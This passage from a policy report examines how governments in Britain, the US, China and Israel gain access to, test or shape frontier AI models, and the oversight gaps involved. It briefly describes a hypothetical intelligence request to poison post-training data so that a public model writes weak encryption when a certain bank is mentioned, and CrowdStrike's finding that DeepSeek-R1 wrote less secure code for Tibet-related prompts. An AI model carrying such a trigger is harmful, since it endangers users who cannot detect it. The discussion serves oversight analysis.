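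In return, AISI could offer developers expert testing, with results that outsiders are more likely to believe than the developers' own. It has £360 million of government money, and in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

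The institute is civilian, but it works closely with the intelligence services. In February 2025, when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, the technology secretary said its scientists were building on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

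This connection makes it hard to tell what the NSA's British counterparts meant when they said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. Axios, which reported the statement, did not explain what they used the model for. Specialists from the cyber centre may simply have helped AISI test it. GCHQ may also have used it on its own problems, in which case a testing agreement with a civilian body gave an intelligence agency a model that Anthropic had withheld from nearly everyone. A company that wanted to prevent this could specify who may log in and for what purpose, and could check compliance from its own logs if the model ran on its servers.

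AISI's findings may also reach intelligence agencies outside Britain. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on AI risks, with sensitive reports going through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies share much of what they collect.

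The public knows little about any of this. When a member of Parliament asked which developers had given AISI their latest models before release, the government replied that it did not give a running commentary on the models being tested (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In September 2026 the chairman of the Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date in the recess (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted evidence about AI and jobs rather than about GCHQ, but difficulty arranging meetings also makes it hard for Parliament to review the institute.

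### The interruption of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations, all of them American, but not to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

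Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of the report (*White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request is fairly well established, since an unnamed official on each side described it. It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, which the company did not explain in public.

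The American official also told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both can be true if the Americans had already finished their own tests of Astra, since the request set the order of testing and did not permanently ban sharing.

There is a reasonable argument for that order, because a model that finds flaws in American networks is more dangerous while those flaws remain open, and each additional organisation that has the model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and eWeek points out that a tester who gets the model after launch can still find problems, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before anyone uses them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency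 concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

The administration then reversed its position. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it was unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit.

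By December AISI clearly had deep access to at least one company's models again. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Both broke into a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*).

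A request from Washington apparently interrupted the institute's access, and a decision in Washington restored it, without any change in British law. Britain had no procedure for appealing, so it sent a minister to lobby. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

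A statutory right to test models would help only partly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American scheme's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models under published rules. Such a law gives a company a reason to cooperate that a phone call from a White House official cannot remove. But the EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to Americans. If Washington formally prohibited an export, a company would also have to choose which government to disobey, and the American government can do far more damage to the company.

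Britain is trying to become less dependent on American AI. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government was investing £500 million in British AI firms and £1.1 billion in AI hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to RUSI, a group including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Until such a model can compete with the American ones, Britain could more cheaply download open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw. However, many of the most popular open models are Chinese, and Chinese law requires developers to shape their public models' answers.

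### Secret notices and the order to Apple

Britain has no general power to make a company show it an unreleased model, but it can secretly order a company to make its users' messages readable. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister may give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which obliges it to build or keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner, normally a retired senior judge, must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal the notice's existence without the minister's permission. Investigators still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

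In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The British government reportedly demanded the ability to read any Apple user's encrypted cloud backups, worldwide. Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts those backups with keys that only the user holds, so Apple could not have complied without weakening the product. Apple instead stopped offering the feature in Britain and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked to keep the case's existence secret, but the judges refused in April.

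The American government also objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice, this time covering only British users' backups. The British government would neither confirm nor deny the notices. Apple could resist because it had a feature to withdraw, money for a legal challenge and its own government's support, while a small British company would have had only the legal challenge.

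Britain could probably use the same power on an AI company. The Act's definition of a telecommunications service covers services that help people create, manage or store communications, and its definition of communications includes signals "between a person and a thing". A chatbot with British users seems to fit both, though no court is publicly known to have ruled on it. A notice might then require the company to be able to supply a suspect's conversations in readable form. This would change little for most chatbots, because the company can already read the conversations, but it would matter much more to a company that wanted to offer AI chats it could not read.

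A notice to alter a model is harder to justify under the Act. The ability that the company builds must serve a warrant or authorisation for interception, obtaining communications data, or "equipment interference" (hacking). Training a chatbot to favour the government's foreign policy would serve none of these. The difficult case is an AI agent with permission to open a suspect's files. Officials might argue that a hacking warrant covers making the agent copy those files to the police, and that the company must be able to supply an agent that does so. A judge would have to find this necessary and proportionate, and there is no public example of it. Tests of the version everyone else uses would not reveal such an agent.

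### What Chinese law requires of companies

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request such help. The law also requires the agencies to respect citizens' rights. It does not mention AI, back doors or model weights, so whether it covers access to AI models depends on how broadly "support" is interpreted.

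Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security, argued soon after the law appeared that it moved China from defence to offence, because it gave companies a positive duty to help the agencies collect intelligence. But in a 2018 declaration for Huawei, the telecommunications company, lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told American regulators that Chinese law did not empower the agencies to make manufacturers plant back doors in equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, was unconvinced, arguing that limits in the text would protect a company only if some institution could enforce them against the government and the Communist Party. Jeremy Daum of Yale argued in a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter*, that critics exaggerate what the text requires, but that the state's hold over companies does not depend on it.

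Clarke and Daum have the better argument. An agency that wanted a developer's help could also threaten its licences, investors or managers. Yahoo lost a secret court case challenging American surveillance, but the judges could have ruled for it. No Chinese company is known to have brought such a case.

There is also little evidence of how Chinese agencies use this position with AI developers. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official worked for a rival government. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that an agency has hidden anything in DeepSeek's models.

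### How the content rules shape Chinese models

China's government shapes public models through published rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

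A technical standard published in 2024 turned the values into numbers. A company had to prepare three sets of test questions:

- at least 2,000 questions on the prohibited kinds of content, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with refusals of at least 95 per cent;
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, with refusals of at most 5 per cent.

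The last set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms, because a model that refuses everything sensitive would not pass. Such training controls the model much more closely than a list of banned words does. The rules do not cover a model that an intelligence agency uses only internally, so the agency's version could give franker answers than the public one.

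In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly asked four Chinese and five American models 145 political questions in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

Censorship of the Chinese internet could explain part of the gap, since a model trained on censored text learns less about forbidden subjects. But the Chinese models also refused far more often in English, for which much uncensored text exists, which suggests that the companies' own training and filtering mattered too. The comparison cannot distinguish restrictions the regulator required from those the companies added out of caution.

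Slanted answers may affect users more than refusals do, though refusals are easy to count. CAISI, the American testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models in its comparison. CAISI belongs to a government that wants people to prefer American models, so its choice of narratives deserves some scepticism, but its result is in the same direction as Pan and Xu's.

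Political training may also have effects that nobody ordered. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of code written by DeepSeek-R1. It ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. The model produced code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive. When the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent:

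27.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.43, an increase of about 43 per cent

CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to react negatively to certain subjects might have unintentionally affected the code it writes. It did not claim that anyone had planned this. A Tibetan engineer could not tell such an accident from a deliberate backdoor, because in both cases an innocent detail in the prompt makes the code less safe. Even where the rules are public, users do not know all the effects of the training based on them.

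When a model's weights are open, outsiders can try to remove its slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China, and reported that the model kept its reasoning ability. Perplexity's experts knew which subjects to look for because China's censorship is well known, but they could not have listed the triggers of a hidden loyalty in the same way.

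### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material there. By July 2025 the unit reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure, mostly in the Netherlands, which is equal to about 200 million hours of audio. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit would store.

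In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft announced that it had investigated and found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm and investigated again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

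Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, contracts and emails, and had not read the customer's data. Such records can show how much a customer stores and where, but not that the files contain the calls of people in Gaza. Journalists learned that from sources close to the operation. Microsoft had missed it a few months earlier, but could confirm the story fairly quickly once it knew what to look for.

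It could also withdraw services, but with limited effect. According to The Guardian, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Losing the AI services may not have set the unit back far either. The same three outlets had reported in March 2025 that it was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, though they could not establish whether the model was in use.

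Israel's government had anticipated that a supplier might decide to withdraw its services. According to the same outlets, its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Project Nimbus, forbids the companies to cut off a government customer, even for breaking their usual terms of service. The outlets also reported that if a foreign court made a company hand over Israeli data and keep the disclosure secret, the company would covertly alert Israel by paying it a sum based on that country's dialling code, for example 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon denied evading legal orders.

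Microsoft was well placed to learn how its customer was using its services and to cut them off. The data sat on its own servers, its contract allowed it to stop, and journalists had sources inside the operation. A company whose model runs on an agency's isolated network usually has no records of how the model is used and no way to shut it off.

### Four questions

The table compares these arrangements with the American scheme for early access.

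| Arrangement | Is access compelled? | Is it secret? | Can the company refuse? | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American early access | No, but officials have other means of pressure | The terms and the threshold are | Legally yes, at some risk | Mainly the executive branch itself |
| Testing by AISI | No | Partly; AISI publishes some results | Yes, and Washington can ask it to | Ministers and committees of Parliament |
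| British capability notice | Yes | Yes, unless it leaks or a tribunal discloses it | It can appeal or withdraw the product | A judicial commissioner beforehand, a tribunal afterwards |
| Chinese intelligence law | Yes, at least on the broad reading | Yes | Hardly | No independent body is known to |
| Chinese content rules | Yes, for public services in mainland China | The rules are public, but much of the testing is not | Only by staying out of that market | The regulator that enforces them |
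| Unit 8200's use of Azure | No; it was a commercial contract | Until journalists reported it | Yes, and Microsoft eventually did | Microsoft, after the press reports |

Compulsory measures are not always more secret than voluntary arrangements. China's content rules are compulsory, but they are published, so researchers could design tests for their effects. Israel's Unit 8200 compelled nobody, but the public learned what it stored on Azure only because people with inside knowledge talked to reporters.

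The British notice has the most independent review of the six, because a judge must approve it before the company receives it. The judge assesses whether the government's reasons for surveillance justify the burden on the company and its users. None of these arrangements has an independent judge make that assessment when an agency asks a developer to change how a model behaves.

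## Oversight in force and oversight proposed

A secret court, two committees of Congress and inspectors general oversee American intelligence agencies, which must also follow rules that the Attorney General approves. Congress and past presidents designed most of this oversight to control how agencies collect and search people's messages. It is much weaker when an agency wants to change an AI model, or when officials pressure the company that makes one.

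### Section 702 and searches by a model

Section 702, the law behind PRISM, expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had last renewed it in April 2024, for two years. In April 2026 it passed two short extensions because House leaders could not win over Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House rejected another extension on 11 June. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Democrats had refused to back it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence. The surveillance continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved another year of it on 17 March.

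In the same ruling, the court reportedly objected to filters that analysts used on messages the government had already collected. An analyst could call up everything involving a foreign target, then narrow the results to one American who had been in contact with the target. Since 2024 the law has required approval, a written justification and a record for searches for an American's messages. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that the agencies did not log the narrowing as a search, so nobody audited it or included it in the yearly count. The court reportedly found that the narrowing was a search of that American and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing. The government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, so the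 public knows its contents only from press reports and senators' remarks.

The ruling matters for AI because a language model is a flexible filter. Suppose an analyst gives a model 10,000 messages to and from an Iranian arms dealer and asks what a woman in Denver told him. Under the court's reported reasoning, that question is a search about the woman and needs a justification and a record. Suppose instead that the analyst asks only who might know where the dealer is, and the model identifies her. The statute defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve messages, and the analyst typed no term about her. The agency could argue that it never searched for her, although the model read her messages more closely than a keyword search would have. Congress could close this gap by applying the rules whenever a model's answer concerns an identifiable American.

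Automation also multiplies small error rates. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. If an AI agent ran a million searches at that rate, it would break the rules 14,000 times:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.986) = 14,000

In April the House passed a bill that would renew Section 702 until April 2029. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill would require FBI lawyers' approval for searches for Americans, have the intelligence director's office review each search, and make knowing violations a crime. It would not require a warrant, and these checks apply to the FBI rather than the NSA. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

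Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wants to renew Section 702 before then because he expects "a very different 702" from the new Congress. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes a letter from more than two dozen civil liberties groups that want Congress to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills. The groups warn that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, fears that companies will stop complying if the lapse continues, but he testified that it had not substantially reduced collection. Since the court's order lasts until 17 March 2027, Congress has time to see the ruling and hold a separate vote on warrants.

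### Rules that apply without a court order

Most of the NSA's collection abroad falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. Agencies must handle information about Americans under procedures that the Attorney General approves, including when they feed it to a model. No court approves the operations, and a president can change the order unilaterally.

The order also bars intelligence agencies from having someone secretly join an American organisation to influence it, with narrow exceptions for FBI investigations and for groups that act for a foreign power. Placing an undeclared officer at OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers would break this rule. But the order also lets agencies sign contracts without revealing who is paying, so an agency might instead try to work through a firm that sells training data. OpenAI would then have no undeclared officer on its staff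 to detect.

The law on covert action, meaning attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role, sets another limit. The president must approve each covert action in writing and tell the intelligence committees, though in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight leaders of Congress. The law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, so a hidden political slant in a chatbot that Americans use would almost certainly be illegal. However, an operation whose main purpose is to gather intelligence does not count as covert action. An agency that got a model to leave security holes in foreign customers' software in order to spy on them would only have to report the operation to the committees as a significant intelligence activity.

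The committees control the agencies' budgets and can demand documents, but they mostly rely on the agencies to learn what to ask about. The Swiss committee that oversaw the intelligence services looked into cryptology twice without learning who had owned Crypto AG. Inspectors general are closer to the agencies' work and can read classified records, question staff and demand documents from companies, but they cannot order an agency to stop an activity. The legal limits on removing them have also proved weak in practice. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them.

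That same month Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed PRISM in 2014. This left the board with one member, and it needs three to open inquiries or issue reports of its own. Even at full strength, the board reviews only measures against terrorism, so an NSA test of a model's hacking ability would normally be outside its remit.

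Courts protect companies from government pressure better than they protect users. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech the officials dislike. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it held that people who accused officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts lacked standing to sue, because they could not show that the pressure had injured them and would do so again. The user of a secretly altered chatbot would have even more trouble showing this, since she would not know about the alteration.

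| Rule or overseer | Use of a model | Change to a public model | Pressure on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Covers searches of messages collected under it | No | Companies can challenge an order for messages in the secret court |
| Executive Order 12333 | Covers information about Americans | Bars secretly joining a company to influence it | No |
| Covert action law | Only in operations to influence events abroad | Yes, unless the main purpose is spying | No |
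| Intelligence committees | Yes, if they hear of it | Yes, if they hear of it | Yes, when an intelligence agency applies it |
| Inspectors general | Yes, within their own agency | Yes, if their agency took part | Yes, if their agency took part |
| Privacy board | Only in work against terrorism | Hardly | No |
| Ordinary courts | Rarely, because people cannot prove that it affected them | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, if the company sues over an official act |

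### A bill to make NSA review compulsory

When Trump signed the voluntary scheme in June, Representative Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, complained that it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the review compulsory.

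As MeriTalk describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill therefore covers more dangers than the executive order does.

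Suppose a company submits Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of the executive order, on 1 April. The NSA has until 1 May to finish its review, or until 31 May if it extends the review. If it recommends that Heron refuse to plan attacks on power stations, the company generally has to make that change before releasing the model. If the NSA does not finish on time, the company may release Heron anyway.

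This default protects companies from indefinite review. It also gives the NSA a reason to make a recommendation before the deadline, even if it has not finished its assessment. A company that substantially modified its model six times a year could still be under review for 180 to 360 days of that year, though it could do other work in the meantime. The number of reviews would depend on what counts as a "substantial" modification.

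The duty to carry out recommendations is the bill's largest change. No published rule now gives an intelligence agency the power to shape a model that the public uses, and the bill would give the NSA that power. Most recommendations would probably be sensible, but unless the rules confined the NSA to the listed dangers, the duty could also cover an order to change how a model answers questions about a foreign war. Publishing the recommendations, with technical details removed, would make such misuse much harder.

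Gottheimer says private testers can help companies but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. He is right that part of this work requires clearance, but that doesn't mean the NSA should do it, because the NSA also wants to use the models. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the agency's access as "full", and a compulsory review with that access would let it regularly see every leading company's unreleased models.

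### Bills about developers and suppliers

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the summer of 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead put a civilian department in charge. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An earlier 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have applied such audits to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and had CAISI certify the auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

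The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or even internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would be a more honest tool than the export letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June, because the secretary would have to state the danger. But it would still give one official a great deal of power, which would be safer if paired with a right to a quick hearing.

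Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would let states keep stricter laws, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Outsiders would learn more about the developers, but very little about what an intelligence agency does with its own copy of a model.

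Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon's AI suppliers to disclose more about their security. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the maker of the model they use had spent $1 billion on AI research in three years. A company would have to describe how it vets staff and protects its weights, report sabotage or manipulation of its models, and confirm every 90 days that the information was still correct. It would have to report an acute danger to national security within 72 hours, and the defense secretary would then have a week to tell the armed services committees. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that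 suppliers would have to report who has access to the weights and the training.

This is useful against foreign spies, but it mainly tells the Pentagon more about the companies and gives outsiders little insight into the Pentagon. An intelligence officer seeking a helper inside a company would also want a list of the people who control a model's training. The bill would be safer if it kept such information with security staff and away from those who recruit sources.

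Another House bill could conflict with NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable a system they depend on without the government's approval. A statute would override the memorandum, so Congress would have to decide whether classified copies need an exception. It could let the company build the shutdown mechanism but have a government official activate it.

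### Authorisation bills and a plan for outside assessors

The yearly intelligence bill would do more about the agencies' own conduct. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the Director of National Intelligence would have to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before the agencies deployed it. The director would also have to issue a policy on AI agents and review how agencies use AI to select targets for lethal attacks. The NSA's AI Security Center would offer outside researchers a place to test models, including unreleased ones.

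Advance notice is the most valuable of these, because the committees could object before an agency had built its work around the tool. Its weakness is the word "novel", since an agency that has used a model to summarise foreign messages might not consider it novel to run the same model on Americans' travel records. The law could avoid this dispute by listing changes that always need a report, such as a new kind of data about Americans or a new power to act without approval.

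The committee's bill would also create a fellowship that temporarily places intelligence staff in technology companies. The agencies would learn openly how the companies work, which fits the rule in Executive Order 12333 against undisclosed participation. The companies would be wise to keep the fellows away from post-training. An intelligence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) also addressed extending models, with a section on harmonising the agencies' policies for training them on classified data.

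The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes improving the voluntary scheme rather than replacing it. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for dangerous models and decides which ones meet it. The Treasury and CISA help set the threshold, so she overstates his part in that task, but nobody outside the government checks the result. She would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they already have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from AI developers. She would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

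The research centres would be independent of the companies, but the ones Liu names depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to contradict its main customer's judgment of a model. Funding this work through the Commerce Department would help. She would leave the final decision to the agencies, so a disagreement would matter only if Congress or the public heard about it.

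### What the new Congress can do

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Gottheimer's bill was in two House committees, and the Banks-Gillibrand bill in the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Senate Intelligence Committee had recommended its own bill to the full chamber in August. Congress often adds intelligence provisions to the yearly defence bill, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) proposes adding limits on military AI to it too. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders were about to release the defence bill's final text and had agreed to include new limits on chip exports. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

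The Democrats will then have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so they will need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto if every member votes, they will need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, 31 and 11 more than they have. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and the Democrats have not agreed on what a law should contain, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

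Democratic committee chairmen can issue subpoenas without a Republican vote or the president's signature, so the public is likely to get hearings before a law. Democrats have already signalled that they will examine federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. They could begin by asking for the August framework, which the White House has kept private although it is unclassified.

### Case one: Americans' purchased data

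Suppose an intelligence agency buys the location records of 50 million phones and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest. Section 702 does not apply, because the agency bought the records rather than collecting them under that law. The Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had obtained from a phone company by court order, and agencies have maintained that they need no warrant to buy records. Their own rules on purchased data add some protection, but they can change those rules.

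The AI bills would not help much here, because they deal with dangerous models and careless companies. In this case the model works as it should, and an audit of the company would find nothing wrong. The committees might learn of the use once, through the Senate's advance notice of novel uses. A law on the data would settle the matter. The House passed one in 2024, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never voted on it. Thomas Massie's Surveillance Accountability Act would require probable cause before federal law enforcement gets private digital data, but it has sat in committee since April, and it is not obvious that "law enforcement" would include the NSA.

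Agencies object that a foreign spy or an advertiser can buy the same records, so it would be odd to bar only the government from buying them. They have a point about the records' availability, which Congress could address by banning their sale to everyone. But unlike an advertiser, the government can put someone on a watch list after learning that she went to a protest. Requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would still let the agency use the records to find foreign spies.

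### Case two: a secret request to change a public model

An intelligence officer could ask an engineer at an AI company to add a few hundred examples to the post-training data so that the public model writes weak encryption whenever a user's project mentions a certain foreign bank. Because the purpose is spying, the covert action law probably would not apply. The main federal law against computer crime exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity. The agency would have to tell the intelligence committees, but no judge would see the request. The bank's customers would bear the risk that a criminal also found the weakness.

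The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require a company that discovered the change to report it to the Defense Department. That would be the right place to report a change planted by a foreign service, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if the NSA had planted it, the report would go to the agency's own department. A company that had agreed to the request would presumably report nothing.

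Gottheimer's bill might even make such a request easier to hide, because the NSA could present it as another safety recommendation. Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would offer more protection if they could read the training data, but detecting that a model has been altered is difficult even with good access. The law should therefore cover requests for changes as well as the altered models. Congress could require any agency that wants a change to a public model to ask in writing, through a civilian office that sends copies to the committees and the company's auditor. An official who bypassed that office would know he was breaking the law, and the engineer he asked would know it too.

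### Case three: flaws kept for attack

The review board that decides whether the government should reveal software flaws operates under executive policy. The Senate's intelligence bill addresses it in a limited way, by telling the NSA's director to evaluate how well the board's process identifies vulnerabilities in AI. That wording appears to mean weaknesses in AI systems themselves, and it may leave out the far more numerous weaknesses that AI systems find in routers and hospital software. The director would also be judging a process in which his own agency has the most at stake.

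A compulsory review would make this case more urgent, since the NSA would test every covered model and could use each one to find security flaws. The strongest argument for secrecy is that once the manufacturer repairs a flaw, the agency loses a way into an enemy's network, perhaps for good. But companies would be handing over their models because the law required it, for the public's protection, and using those models mainly to stockpile flaws for attacks would be hard to defend.

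A workable rule would automatically send every flaw found in a review to the board. The manufacturer would learn of the flaw within, say, 90 days unless the board voted to keep it secret and gave the committees its reasons. The NSA could still keep a few valuable flaws secret, but it would have to argue for each one, and the number would be small enough for the committees to follow.

### Case four: rules used to punish a company

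Officials who dislike a company could extend every review of its models and never extend its rival's. Gottheimer's bill would limit the delay to 30 extra days per model, which is better than the open-ended order Anthropic received in June. But the bill's deadline would not stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls.

A slow review leaves less evidence than a public designation, so publishing the length of each review would help. Suppose the NSA reviews five models from each of two companies and extends five of the ten reviews, all of them for the same company. If the extensions had fallen at random, the probability that this company would get all five is:

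1 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.4 per cent

(There are 252 ways to choose five reviews out of ten.) This pattern would give a judge or an inspector general good reason to ask for the emails, though it would not prove a grudge, because the company's models might have been harder to test. Published criteria for trusted partners would help a security firm that officials had passed over in the same way.

### The parts of a working system

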